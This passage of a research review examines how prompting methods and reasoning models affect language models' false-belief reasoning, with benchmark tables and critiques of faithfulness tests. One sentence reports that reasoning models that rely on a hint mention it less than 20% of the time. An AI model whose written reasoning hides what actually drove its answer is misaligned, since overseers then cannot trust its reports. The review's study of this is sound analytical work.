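The risk seems greatest for tracking prompts that make the model write lines such as "Mia thinks the key is in the ..." after each event. That wording is almost identical to the sentence that misled OLMo 2. Even if Mia watched the move, the model might write "drawer" and carry the mistake into later steps. "Believes" should have much the same effect as "thinks", while "knows" might have the opposite effect, because it presupposes that what follows is true. "Mia does not know that Noah moved the key" states her ignorance outright. That helps if it is correct, but a model that writes it by habit will get true-belief questions wrong.

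A gain from wording alone should again come with a loss on true-belief questions. BigToM allows a check, because half of the questions that Wilf and colleagues used were of each kind. Their main results give the false-belief scores and the overall averages, and the true-belief scores follow from these:

| Model | False belief: no reasoning | False belief: SimToM | True belief: no reasoning | True belief: SimToM |
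|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.5% | 70.5% | 59.7% | 44.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 41.25% | 61.75% | 61.5% | 54.3% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 41.0% | 70.5% | 91.8% | 92.7% |
| GPT-4 | 89.0% | 92.0% | 96.0% | 98.0% |

The two Llama models show the suspicious pattern. With SimToM, the models have to list the events that the character "knows about", and this wording may have led them to assume that the character had missed something. But they could also have left out events that the character did see, which would produce the same errors. GPT-3.5-Turbo gained almost 30 points on false-belief questions and lost nothing on true-belief ones, so a simple push towards the old answer can't explain its improvement. PICTURE's traces do contain "does not know", yet none of the four models that Jeon and Lee tested with it lost more than a point on BigToM's true-belief questions.

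This doesn't rule out a smaller effect of wording. A prompt could both improve a model's tracking of who saw what and bias it towards the old answer, and the two effects could cancel out on true-belief questions. Jeon and Lee found that even an instruction to ignore what the character thinks raised false-belief accuracy on ToMi, which suggests that at least one model has this bias.

The same effect may appear in BigToM, where some questions are about what a character believes and others are about what the character will do. Wilf and colleagues cite an earlier result in which GPT-3.5-Turbo got only 12.5% of the false-belief questions about actions right. In their own test, it averaged 41% over both types. If its accuracy on action questions was about the same in both experiments, it must have got roughly 70% of the belief questions right. The word "believe" may have helped, but predicting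 an action also takes an extra step of reasoning, which could explain the gap instead.

A better test would change the wording of the prompt without changing the model's task. For the original Mia story, "Which events does Mia know about?" and "Which events happen while Mia is in the kitchen?" should produce the same filtered story. An experimenter could use both prompts on true-belief and false-belief versions of the story, keeping the wording of the final question the same. If the model did better on false beliefs and worse on true ones with the "know" prompt, the difference would be due to the wording.

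## Do the answers depend on the belief states the model writes?

Tracking prompts usually leave the story in the model's context, so a model could write "Mia thinks the key is in the drawer" but still work out its answer, "drawer", directly from the story. In *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026) checked whether the written beliefs and the answers were correct, and whether correct beliefs tended to accompany correct answers.

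### A belief after every sentence

Nickel and colleagues wrote seven scenarios by hand. In some, a character misses a change, as in the Mia story, and in others a container has a misleading label. Each scenario has up to ten altered versions, half of them based on Ullman's alterations, and each version comes with 16 questions, for a total of 1,088. Only about one question in eight is about a false belief. The rest are controls, such as what is really in the container or what someone who has looked inside believes.

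The researchers also annotated the character's belief after each sentence. In one unaltered story, Esther finds a paper bag that contains sweets but is labeled "vegetables". The correct belief is "unknown" until she reads the label and "vegetables" afterwards. Where a sentence allowed more than one reading, they accepted more than one belief.

Six open models from 2023 and 2024 answered each question both directly and by first writing down the character's belief after each sentence. The second method is a tracking prompt, though Nickel and colleagues call it chain-of-thought prompting. They left out reasoning models because they could not control how those models structure their reasoning. The table shows average accuracy on the false-belief questions.

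| Change to the story | Direct answer | With belief tracking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 89.6% |
| A known liar describes the contents | 36.1% | 61.1% |
| The story contains irrelevant details | 66.7% | 78.6% |
| The question is about a different character | 71.5% | 77.1% |
| The container is transparent | 38.9% | 43.5% |
| The character filled or labelled the container | 45.9% | 50.4% |
| The character infers the contents from past experience | 50.8% | 51.9% |
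| The character can't read the label | 35.4% | 27.1% |
| The object is on the container, not in it | 32.9% | 24.2% |
| The object changes by itself | 55.7% | 43.6% |
| The belief follows from someone's likes and dislikes | 37.6% | 25.5% |
| All stories | 49.9% | 53.8% |

Tracking raised accuracy by 22 points on the unaltered stories but by only about 1 point on the altered ones, if each kind of alteration counts equally. Most of the 22-point gain came from two models. Vicuna 33B rose from 27.3% to 81.8% and Yi 34B from 42.9% to 100%, while Llama 3 70B already scored 100% without tracking and Mixtral 8x7B got worse. Across all questions, including the controls, average accuracy rose only from 78.5% to 79.1%.

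The scores in individual rows are imprecise because each model answered at most 14 false-belief questions of each kind. For example, Llama 3 70B scored 57.1% on transparent containers with tracking (95% confidence interval: 33% to 79%).

The two largest losses, of 12.1 points each, came from stories in which the character's belief depends on background knowledge. In one, Charlie buys green mangos without knowing that they turn red as they ripen. In another, Esther gets a gift box from her parents. She once told them that she loves chocolate truffles and dislikes licorice, so she should expect truffles. The box contains licorice, which the story mentions near the end.

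Nickel and colleagues suggest that early details lose influence as the model writes more intermediate steps. The format may also contribute to the error, because the model must update Esther's belief after each sentence, including the one that reveals the licorice. The usual rule updates a belief based on what the character perceives, so it helps little when Esther has to infer what her parents would buy.

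### Do correct beliefs go with correct answers?

Nickel and colleagues count a chain of beliefs as correct if it matches the annotated beliefs in order. The model may leave out repeated beliefs, but its last belief must match the last annotated one. In the Mia story, the annotated beliefs about the key would be "unknown, drawer, drawer, drawer", one for each sentence.

| What the model writes | Correct chain? | Why |
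|---|---|---|
| unknown, drawer, drawer, drawer | yes | It matches every annotated belief. |
| unknown, drawer | yes | It leaves out only repeats. |
| unknown, drawer, drawer, jar | no | It ends with the wrong belief. |
| unknown, unknown, drawer, drawer | no | It records the drawer one sentence late. |

They then calculated the correlation between correct chains and correct answers using the phi coefficient, which is 1 if the two always go together and 0 if they are unrelated. It was 0.58 for Llama 3 70B, 0.55 for Llama 2 70B, 0.49 for DBRX, 0.43 for Mixtral, 0.34 for Vicuna and 0.31 for Yi. Vicuna and Yi fell below 0.4, the minimum the researchers had set for calling a model faithful. These two models had also gained the most from tracking when the stories were unaltered.

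A correlation of 0.4 is compatible with many exceptions. Suppose a model writes 50 correct chains and 50 incorrect ones, and answers correctly after 40 of the correct chains and 20 of the incorrect ones. The correlation is then 0.41, although a third of the correct answers followed an incorrect chain.

The correlations don't establish Nickel and colleagues' conclusion that the models mostly follow the reasoning they write, instead of making it up to justify a guess. A correct chain has to end with the correct belief, which is also the answer to the question. A model that chose its answer first and then wrote beliefs to match would therefore get both the chain and the answer right if it chose "drawer", and both wrong if it chose "jar". Differences in difficulty between stories would also produce a correlation, because a model is more likely to get both right on easy stories.

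The researchers checked for what they call a placebo effect, where tracking raises accuracy even when the written beliefs are wrong. In that case, something other than correct reasoning must be helping. They found this only in Mixtral, which gained about 19 points on questions where its chain was wrong and 7 points where the chain was right.

This comparison is limited evidence against Mixtral. The model probably wrote correct chains mainly for easy stories, which it could often answer without tracking, so the chains had less room to improve its accuracy. Some of the "wrong" chains may also have ended with the right belief, like the last one in the table. For the other five models, the absence of a placebo effect is weak evidence that the answers depend on the chains. It has the same limitation as the correlations, since the researchers observed which chains were wrong rather than introducing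 the errors themselves.

A cleaner test for a placebo effect keeps the format and changes what the model tracks. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026) did this with models that talk to each other and must decide what information to share. One version kept a running record of what every other participant knew, wanted and thought. The control had the same layout, length limit and update schedule, but recorded the model's own plans and obstacles. The version that tracked the other participants did 22% better. This is good evidence that the content of a record can matter, although the task was managing information in a conversation, not answering false-belief questions.

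### Changing a written belief

The direct test is to change one belief the model wrote, such as Mia's from "drawer" to "jar", keep the story the same, and check whether the model's answer changes to match.

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, developed a general form of this test. They chose tasks in which a fixed rule, C, turns a written structure, M, into a decision, Y. For the Mia story, M would be the list of belief states and C would be "give the last place listed for Mia". The test has two parts:

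- Before any edit, the model's decision should follow from what it wrote, so Y = C(M).
- After the experimenter replaces M with an edited version, M*, the new decision should follow from the edit, so Y* = C(M*).

A model that works out its answers from the input without using the belief states it writes can do well on the first part and badly on the second. Nickel and colleagues' correlations are closer to the first part.

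Somov and colleagues tested twelve open models on four tasks, none of them about beliefs. The task closest to belief tracking was predicting the output of a short computer program. The model wrote down the value of each variable after every step, much as a tracker writes down each belief, and the researchers then changed one value. On average, the models' decisions followed from their own traces in 46% of cases, but they also followed from the edited trace in only 23%. For the largest model, Qwen3-235B, the figures were 74% and 16%.

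A model might ignore an edit for a good reason. If it corrects a wrong value by recalculating it from the program, it gets the right output. Similarly, a model that has read that Mia left before the move should disregard an edited line in which she thinks the key is in the jar. Failing the test is therefore not always a fault in the model, but it does mean that the answer didn't depend on the edited line, so that line doesn't explain the answer.

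The results also varied by task. In chemistry grading, where models had to add up points from a checklist, the strongest ones lost only 6 to 13 percentage points after edits. Somov and colleagues suggest that models rely more on a written structure when they need it to decide. A short false-belief story is probably more like the computer program than the checklist, because a capable model can answer directly from the story.

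The models were also more likely to follow an edit that introduced an error than one that fixed an error, which matters for anyone who hopes to correct a tracker by hand. Stronger instructions helped only a little, but the problem largely disappeared when an external tool calculated the decision from the written structure. HopTrace has this advantage because a program looks up the answers in its records.

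An experimenter who edits a belief tracker also has to decide what to do with the lines after the edit. In the Mia story, the model may have written "drawer" three times, so changing one line leaves two that contradict it. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) avoids this problem by corrupting one step and deleting everything after it. *Thought Anchors* (2025) has the model rewrite its reasoning many times from a given sentence onwards, to measure how much that sentence matters.

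*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes between cutting a chain of reasoning, which tests whether the model needs it, and corrupting it, which tests whether wrong reasoning constrains what comes next. It also cites evidence that when reasoning models rely on a hint, they mention it less than 20% of the time, which is a reason to test whether their answers depend on the reasoning they write.

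SimToM and other filtering prompts that discard the original story largely avoid the problem of answers that don't depend on what the model writes, because the model can't go back to what the filter removed. The oracle filter is in effect a large edit, replacing the model's filtered stories with ones filtered by people. Accuracy rose with this replacement, so the answers clearly depended on the filtered text. For prompts that leave the story in view, this dependence needs to be tested.

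### What happens when the edited text is about beliefs?

The closest experiments on belief tasks supply the model with a belief state instead of editing one it wrote before answering. In *Jev-ToM*, Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) ran one such experiment with Jev, a commercial model that chooses between given options and assigns them probabilities without writing any text. They used 400 questions about what a character will do next, half from BigToM and half from SimpleToM, a set of two-sentence stories about people who are unaware of something, such as a hidden defect in their groceries.

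The researchers added a related question about what the character believes or is aware of, followed by either Jev's own answer or the opposite answer.

| Text added to the story | BigToM | SimpleToM |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.0% | 65.0% |
| The belief question | 98.0% | 80.5% |
| The belief question with Jev's answer | 97.5% | 88.5% |
| The belief question with the opposite answer | 97.0% | 75.5% |

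Reversing the supplied belief lowered Jev's accuracy by half a point on BigToM, or one question in 200, and by 13 points on SimpleToM. If Jev had predicted actions from that belief, reversing it should have reversed most of its predictions. The belief had some influence on SimpleToM, but even there Jev did better with the wrong belief than with no addition. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the question, which may have drawn attention to what the character knew.

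Chung and colleagues also found that Jev did exactly as well on SimpleToM when they always supplied the answer "No". A fixed reminder that the character is unaware was therefore enough to produce the gain from adding Jev's answer, without a separate judgement about each character. This makes sense because the benchmark is about people who are unaware of things.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* reports that on SimpleToM, Llama 3.1 8B identified what characters knew 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised its accuracy on behaviour to 63.2%. But if the reminder is nearly always that the character doesn't know something, we can't tell whether the model used the particular belief or followed a general hint.

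The same paper reports a correction test on DynToM, a benchmark about how people's mental states change over several scenes. In this test, a table of correct mental states replaced the model's own notes.

| Model | Direct answer | With the model's own notes | With correct tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.7% | 38.4% | 42.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7% | 20.8% | 22.0% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 13.0% | 14.3% | 14.5% |

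Correct belief tables raised the three small models' scores by less than 4 points over their own notes. Each question has seven or eight options, so GPT-oss was close to guessing throughout. Many questions are about how one mental state led to another, which a model can't simply read off a table. The result is therefore weak evidence that the models ignored the tables, but it does show that models can get most questions wrong even with a correct record of beliefs.

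Text can also have a very large effect on an answer, depending on how the experimenter presents it. In another experiment, Chung and colleagues attached a written reason to each answer option, on questions that Jev had mostly answered correctly. Jev scored 99% when the reasons matched the options, but 25.3% when they swapped the reasons so that the argument for the right answer was next to a wrong option. Irrelevant text made no difference. Jev's choices evidently depended more on which option had a good reason next to it than on the options themselves. An answer can therefore depend heavily on written reasoning without being more accurate.

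Some models have beliefs built in as a separate component, and editing these beliefs changes the models' predictions. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a model that learns from the routes people or programs take and stores whether an agent believes each of 24 places to be open. Changing the entry for the agent's goal to "closed" reliably lowered the predicted probability that the agent was heading there. In *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026), reversing the model's high-confidence beliefs often changed the action it predicted, while reversing uncertain ones had little effect. The size of the edits may explain part of this difference, since moving a belief from 0.1 to 1 is a bigger change than moving it from 0.45 to 1.

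Both models are designed so that their predictions depend on the stored beliefs. A language model that writes beliefs as ordinary text can answer without using them, so these results show that a model can pass the test, but not that a language model given tracking prompts would.

### Starting the answer in someone else's shoes

A less restrictive kind of prompt leaves open what the model writes about a character's mind. *Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes* (Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues, 2025) used a method called Shoes-of-Others, which supplies the first words of the model's output, a technique known as prefilling. For a question about Mia, the output would begin "Let's put ourselves in Mia's shoes", and the model would continue from there.

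The method doesn't require anything in the story to change, so it can also help with questions about emotions, desires and intentions. Shinoda and colleagues tested it on ToMBench and on ToMATO, a conversation benchmark that several of them had built. The table shows average accuracy on first-order questions, each with four answer options.

| Model | Benchmark | Direct answer | "Let's think step-by-step" prefilled | Shoes-of-Others prefilled |
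|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | ToMATO | 65.5% | 65.1% | 67.6% |
| Mistral 7B | ToMBench | 49.3% | 48.1% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | ToMATO | 54.9% | 64.0% | 67.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | ToMBench | 49.2% | 54.6% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | ToMATO | 81.4% | 80.0% | 83.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | ToMBench | 66.0% | 61.3% | 68.0% |

Shoes-of-Others beat the step-by-step opening by 2.5 to 6.7 points in every case. But only Llama 3 8B gained more than 3 points over a direct answer. On ToMATO's second-order questions, Llama 3 70B gained 4.3 points on false beliefs and 4.4 on true ones, so the phrase didn't just make the model more likely to answer as if characters were mistaken.

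The position of the phrase mattered. OpenAI's models don't allow prefilling, so Shinoda and colleagues put the phrase at the end of the prompt instead. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini then did slightly worse on both benchmarks than when they answered directly.

One test of whether the character's name mattered replaced it with "others". Llama 3 8B's accuracy on ToMATO fell from 62.8% to 29.4%, and a clumsier wording without the name lowered it to 16.2%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model probably often failed to give a usable answer. The drop is therefore poor evidence of how much taking a particular person's perspective helps.

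Shinoda and colleagues suggest that Shoes-of-Others works by producing more faithful reasoning. They had GPT-4o mini compare pairs of responses, one with each opening, and judge which reasoning explained its answer more faithfully. They used only questions that Llama 3 8B had answered correctly with both openings. Shoes-of-Others tended to raise accuracy more in the categories of mental state where it won more of these comparisons. Longer reasoning didn't consistently go with higher accuracy, so length alone probably doesn't explain the gains.

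But a judge that reads a finished response can assess only whether the reasoning fits the answer. A model could reach its answer first and then write a convincing account of Mia's point of view. Shinoda and colleagues didn't edit the reasoning to see whether the answer would change, so their evidence, like the correlations from Nickel and colleagues, doesn't show that the answer depends on the reasoning. They acknowledge that the judge may also have biases.

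### Scoring the beliefs directly

A correct answer reveals little about the other beliefs a model would attribute to the same characters. Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) measured these in *OmniToM* by having models list the beliefs of everyone in each of 895 ToMBench stories. The reference lists contain 22,343 facts and beliefs in total.

The main illustration is a false-belief story almost identical to Mia's. A model correctly answers that the absent character will look in the original place, but it also writes that the absent character thinks the other character believes the object is in the new place. In the Mia story, this would be like writing that Mia thinks Noah believes the key is in the jar. Mia missed the move, so she should think Noah still believes it is in the drawer.

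The benchmark uses F1 to score each list against the reference list. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 61.6. Models were better at extracting facts stated by the narrator than at attributing beliefs to particular characters. They also did poorly at labelling information as private, shared or public when researchers supplied the beliefs.

Models sometimes scored very differently on beliefs and answers. Gemma 3 27B came second of nine models for its lists of beliefs but last on ToMBench's questions, answering 54.0% correctly. Llama 3.1 8B scored only 37.2 for its lists but answered 60.8% of the questions correctly. Gemma was an exception, as the other eight models ranked in broadly the same order on both measures. Bawatneh and colleagues also found models that answered every question about a story correctly but credited an absent character with knowing about an event.

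This is good evidence that correct answers don't guarantee a correct account of everyone's beliefs. But the models wrote the beliefs and the answers in separate responses, so it isn't evidence that the models ignored the written beliefs when answering. A model that listed Noah's beliefs wrongly in one response could have represented them correctly while answering a question in another.

The absolute scores also depend heavily on the grading method. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, but it scored only 72.9 itself on a sample that people had annotated. GPT-5 decided which entries matched and agreed with people's decisions 87.8% of the time. When Llama 3.3 70B did the matching instead, scores rose by 14 to 19 points, though the order of the models changed little. So Gemini's score of 61.6 doesn't mean it got nearly 40% of the beliefs wrong.

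### Can a model track a belief without writing it down?

Experiments inside models suggest that it can. In November 2026, Sahin and colleagues studied individual attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to the word a model is processing. For each of the 1,920 heads in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, they took the head's output from one story, put it into a matched story, and measured how much the answer changed.

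Two largely separate groups of attention heads stood out. One, mostly in layers 29 to 35 of 48, responded to whether a character's belief still matched the world. The other, mostly in layers 36 to 46, retrieved the answer. When the researchers changed both the answer and whether the belief matched the world, each head's effect was almost exactly the sum of its effects in the two separate experiments, with a correlation of 0.98. They found a similar division in Gemma 2 27B.

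Like the directions that Sahin and colleagues found, the heads that detected a mismatch were not specific to minds. Across all heads, the effects in belief stories correlated at 0.76 with those for outdated photographs and at 0.90 with those for copied lists in code.

The researchers also changed the mismatch signal just before it reached the retrieving heads. In false-belief stories, those heads had mostly attended to the object's old location, but after the change they attended more to its current one. So the signal seems to work partly by influencing which location these heads attend to.

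These results make it less likely that the model has merely memorized how false-belief stories end, since a Python program doesn't resemble one. They don't rule out other shortcuts. The belief stories used only three templates and first-order questions, and Sahin and colleagues note that the model could still be following an abstract template. Showing that the model detects a mismatch also doesn't explain how it does so. In the Mia story, whether there is a mismatch depends on whether she saw the move. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) comes closer to explaining this. Sahin and colleagues describe it as finding a signal for whether one character can observe another, which controls whether a change enters the observer's belief.

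The models that Sahin and colleagues studied distinguished outdated beliefs from current ones even though they had to answer with only a location or a similar short phrase, so a model doesn't need to write out its reasoning to answer a simple false-belief question. When a tracking prompt makes a model write "Mia thinks the key is in the drawer", the line may just record something the model had already computed.

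Writing beliefs down could still help, because a model might handle one outdated belief internally but lose track of several nested ones. Sahin and colleagues didn't test nested beliefs, repeated changes or written traces.

Their method could help settle the question for a tracking prompt. An experimenter could let the model write down what Mia believes, then change the mismatch signal only while the model produces its final answer, leaving the written text as it was. If the answer switched to "jar" while the trace still read "drawer", the written line wouldn't have been enough to determine the answer. Changing the line to "jar" and leaving the signal alone would show whether the text could override what the model had worked out from the story. The effects of the text and the signal would be hard to separate completely, because the same heads might also respond to the written line, which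 no longer matches where the key is.

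## Do models trained to reason still need these prompts?

A reasoning model might work out what Mia saw without being prompted to, as some models seem to take a character's perspective on their own. De Haan and colleagues gave Claude a story about schoolmates and asked whether Ama thought that Matthias believed that Hannah liked him. Claude answered "no". The summary of its reasoning described what Hannah believes about Ama's beliefs and noted that the story never gives Ama's own view.

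If models did this reliably, prompts for filtering and tracking would be redundant. Researchers disagree about whether they do, and some of the best-known evidence comes from an experiment that may have cut models off before they could answer.

### Reasoning models and their plain counterparts

In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues compared five reasoning models with four plain ones on Hi-ToM, ToMATO and ToMBench. The Qwen3 models can run with reasoning on or off, so both versions in those pairs have the same weights. The table lists the plain model's accuracy first, then the reasoning model's.

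| Pair | Hi-ToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o3 | 60.7% → 74.7% | 82.2% → 81.7% | 79.7% → 81.8% |
| GPT-4o → o4-mini | 60.7% → 54.7% | 82.2% → 79.2% | 79.7% → 80.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4% → 54.9% | 78.2% → 74.9% | 76.3% → 80.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off → on | 55.8% → 48.1% | 70.5% → 64.8% | 67.4% → 72.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off → on | 58.6% → 68.0% | 73.2% → 71.4% | 75.4% → 77.5% |

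The reasoning model did better in every pair on ToMBench and worse in every pair on ToMATO. It did worse in three of the five pairs on Hi-ToM.

Longer reasoning also seemed to lower scores on Hi-ToM. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers were mostly very long, most often 8,000 to 10,000 characters. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% at its lowest reasoning effort setting and 69.3% at its highest. Stopping Qwen3-8B's reasoning after 1,500 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and making it answer raised its score from 48.1% to 70.6%. On ToMATO and ToMBench, the effort setting made little difference.

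Gong and colleagues call this a "slow thinking collapse". They argue that a model can check its intermediate steps in maths but not in theory-of-mind tasks, so extended reasoning adds noise and can override a correct initial answer. This would make sense for questions about emotions or intentions. But the collapse appeared on Hi-ToM, and the explanation fits that benchmark poorly because a short program can compute the answers to its questions.

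### Did the models run out of room?

A limit on response length could explain this more simply. Gong and colleagues capped each response at 2,048 tokens wherever the model allowed it. At roughly four characters per token, that is a little over 8,000 characters, about where DeepSeek-R1's errors peak. A model that reaches the cap while still reasoning never gives an answer. Harder questions need longer reasoning, so they would hit the cap more often and would seem to cause a collapse.

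A separate experiment supports this explanation. *Active Confusion Expression in Large Language Models* (Du, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tested several of the same models on Hi-ToM with a cap of 8,192 tokens.

| Model | Cap of 2,048 tokens | Cap of 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.4% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 55.8% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 58.6% | 56.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.9% | 77.3% |
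| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 48.1% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 68.0% | 88.0% |

The plain models' scores differed by less than 4 points between the two experiments, while the reasoning models scored 20 to 27 points higher with the larger token cap. With reasoning on, the two Qwen3 models used an average of 3,300 to 3,800 tokens per question, so a typical response would have exceeded the smaller cap. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 7,710 tokens, so even the larger cap probably cut off some of its responses. The experiments also differed in other settings, such as the randomness of the output, but those differences barely affected the plain models.

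The cap probably caused much of the apparent collapse on Hi-ToM. It would also explain why stopping Qwen3-8B after 1,500 tokens helped so much, since the model then had about 500 tokens left to answer. It is less clear whether the cap explains o3's decline. If the cap applied to o3's hidden reasoning, o3 would have reached it more often at higher effort, but Gong and colleagues don't say whether it applied.

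The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) takes the collapse at face value. It contrasts the collapse with the success of ThoughtTracing, which weighs several hypotheses about a character's mind, and concludes that the structure of reasoning matters more than its quantity. That may be true, but the comparison is poor evidence for it because many models could not finish their reasoning.

The small losses on ToMATO are harder to attribute to the cap, because DeepSeek-R1's errors there were less concentrated in long responses. *PerSo* (2026), a benchmark of persuasion scenarios, found similar losses in three sizes of Qwen-3.5, where turning reasoning on lowered accuracy on belief questions by 1.5 to 2.5 points. The paper's explanation is that people in these scenarios tend to express their beliefs openly, so reasoning adds complexity without clarity.

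More reasoning can also shift a model's errors from one kind of question to another. de Haan and colleagues reprint the results that Kim and colleagues obtained on reworded ToMi stories, which include three effort settings for OpenAI's o3-mini:

| Reasoning effort | False-belief questions | True-belief questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| Medium | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
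| High | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |

At higher effort, o3-mini apparently became more likely to answer as if a character had missed the move, whether or not that was true. By contrast, the true-belief accuracy of OpenAI's larger o1 rose from 37% at low effort to 49% at high effort.

### Answer options, error types and two remedies

Gong and colleagues also removed Hi-ToM's 15 answer options and had the models write the location themselves. Accuracy rose from 54.9% to 69.1% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 48.1% to 62.9% for Qwen3-8B with reasoning, but fell from 55.7% to 51.0% for Qwen3-8B without reasoning. They conclude that options lead reasoning models to try to justify each candidate instead of working through the story. In the example they print, the model does this when it has options and goes through the events in order when it doesn't. But checking 15 candidates also uses tokens, so removing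 the options may have helped partly by letting more responses finish.

The effect of answer options varies widely among newer models. With extended thinking off, You et al. gave four of them the same HopToM questions, once without options and once with seven. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 34.0% without options and 92.4% with them. Gemini 3 Flash gained about 10 points, GPT-6 Sol gained 3, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 6. The researchers suggest that options can supply clues and let a model eliminate wrong answers. Whatever the reason, the 58-point gap means that Claude's score with options is weak evidence of how well it tracks beliefs on its own.

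Gong and colleagues read the models' incorrect responses to find out what goes wrong in the reasoning itself. Apart from matching options, they found five kinds of error. The examples below apply them to the Mia story.

| Error | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence grounding | Gives an answer that the text doesn't support | "The basket sounds plausible", although the story has no basket |
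| State tracking | Updates a belief because of an event the character didn't witness | "The last move put the key in the jar, so Mia thinks it is there" |
| Perspective attribution | Answers from the wrong person's point of view | Gives Noah's own belief when the question is what he thinks Mia believes |
| Discourse misinterpretation | Treats a claim as a fact | "Noah said the key is in a bowl, so it is in a bowl" |
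| Common sense and causation | Imposes a familiar plot on the story | "Noah moved the key, so he must be playing a trick on Mia" |

A filtering prompt is meant to prevent the state-tracking and perspective errors, and would do little about the others. The paper doesn't count how often each kind occurred, so we can't tell how many errors such a prompt could fix.

The researchers' own remedies don't mention anyone's perspective. Slow-to-Fast counts how many times the model writes "wait", which often marks the start of another round of checking. Just before the third "wait", it inserts a sentence telling the model to answer from intuition. Think-to-Match also hides the answer options until the model has finished reasoning.

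On Hi-ToM, Slow-to-Fast raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, from 57.1% to 70.1%. Qwen3-8B rose from 48.1% to 55.7%, the same score it got with reasoning turned off, and Qwen3-32B hardly changed. On ToMATO and ToMBench, most changes were small and some were negative. Think-to-Match also helped on Hi-ToM but not on the other two benchmarks, where a question can have many reasonable answers and the model's own answer might not be among the options.

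Both remedies may work mainly by making the model answer before it reaches the cap. Slow-to-Fast is still a useful baseline for other methods because it shows the effect of interruption alone, with a 13-point gain from a sentence that contains no information about the story.

### Steadier reasoning or a new ability?

de Haan and colleagues reach a more favourable view of reasoning models. They gave several of them classic false-belief stories, stories involving lies and sarcasm, a test of memory for complicated social situations, and the 14 questions they had based on Ullman's alterations. Claude provides the best comparison because it was the only one they could run with its thinking turned off.

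Claude got full marks on first-order and second-order false-belief stories, with or without thinking. On the 14 altered questions, it earned 10 points with thinking and 7 without. In one, Jake puts toys in a box, labels it "nike shoes", and then reads the label. Without thinking, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When asked why, it changed its answer to toys, since Jake had put them there.

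This earned half a point, and it illustrates their main claim, that reasoning models find the right line of reasoning more reliably but don't have a new way of thinking about minds. They cite earlier research finding that training for reasoning mostly makes a model better at reaching solutions it could already find given enough attempts. They also point to prompts such as SimToM, arguing that if a prompt can make a model answer correctly, the model must already have had the ability.

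The argument is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. The researchers acknowledge that Claude with its thinking turned off is not the same as Claude before it was trained to reason. They propose sampling many answers from a model before and after that training. This would show whether the training added a new ability or made the model more reliable at solving altered stories it could already sometimes solve.

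The cited benchmark results are also mixed. On FANToM's strictest score, where one wrong answer can cancel the credit for several right ones, GPT-4o got 11.1% and o1 got 28% to 38%, depending on reasoning effort. Steadier reasoning would produce a gain like o1's, but o3-mini, also a reasoning model, never scored above 1.9%.

### Inserting the state of the world when the model gets confused

Du and colleagues tried to help reasoning models while they are still thinking. They compared 100 correct and 100 incorrect responses from DeepSeek-R1, and found that the incorrect ones were longer and contained more words such as "tricky" and "confused". Their method uses these words as a signal:

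1. A model builds a running text description of the story that records where the characters and objects are after each event. The researchers call this a textual world model.
2. The reasoning model begins to answer the question, and a program watches for any of 15 words that suggest confusion.
3. When one appears, the program pauses the model and inserts the relevant part of the description right after the word.
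4. The model continues from there. The program can step in again if the confusion returns, up to a fixed limit, which was three in the main experiment.

In the Mia story, the inserted text might record that Mia left the kitchen before Noah moved the key to the jar. The method resembles a tracking prompt, but it inserts the record only when the model seems to need it. The table shows accuracy with and without the method.

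| Model | ToMi | Hi-ToM | ExploreToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.3% → 57.3% | 43.3% → 49.3% | 60.7% → 61.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 70.3% → 72.3% | 59.0% → 61.3% | 65.3% → 66.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 79.3% → 83.7% | 69.3% → 76.7% | 69.7% → 72.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 74.7% → 75.3% | 74.7% → 74.7% | 67.7% → 69.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning on | 76.0% → 76.7% | 83.3% → 85.0% | 71.0% → 71.3% |
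| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 81.3% → 81.3% | 88.0% → 88.7% | 74.3% → 76.0% |

The distilled 32-billion-parameter model gained the most. With up to five interventions, its Hi-ToM score reached 79.3%, and its average response length fell from 7,541 tokens to 3,421. None of the Qwen3 models gained more than 2 points on any benchmark. Turning reasoning on had helped them far more, raising Qwen3-32B from 64.3% to 81.3% on ToMi and from 56.3% to 88.0% on Hi-ToM.

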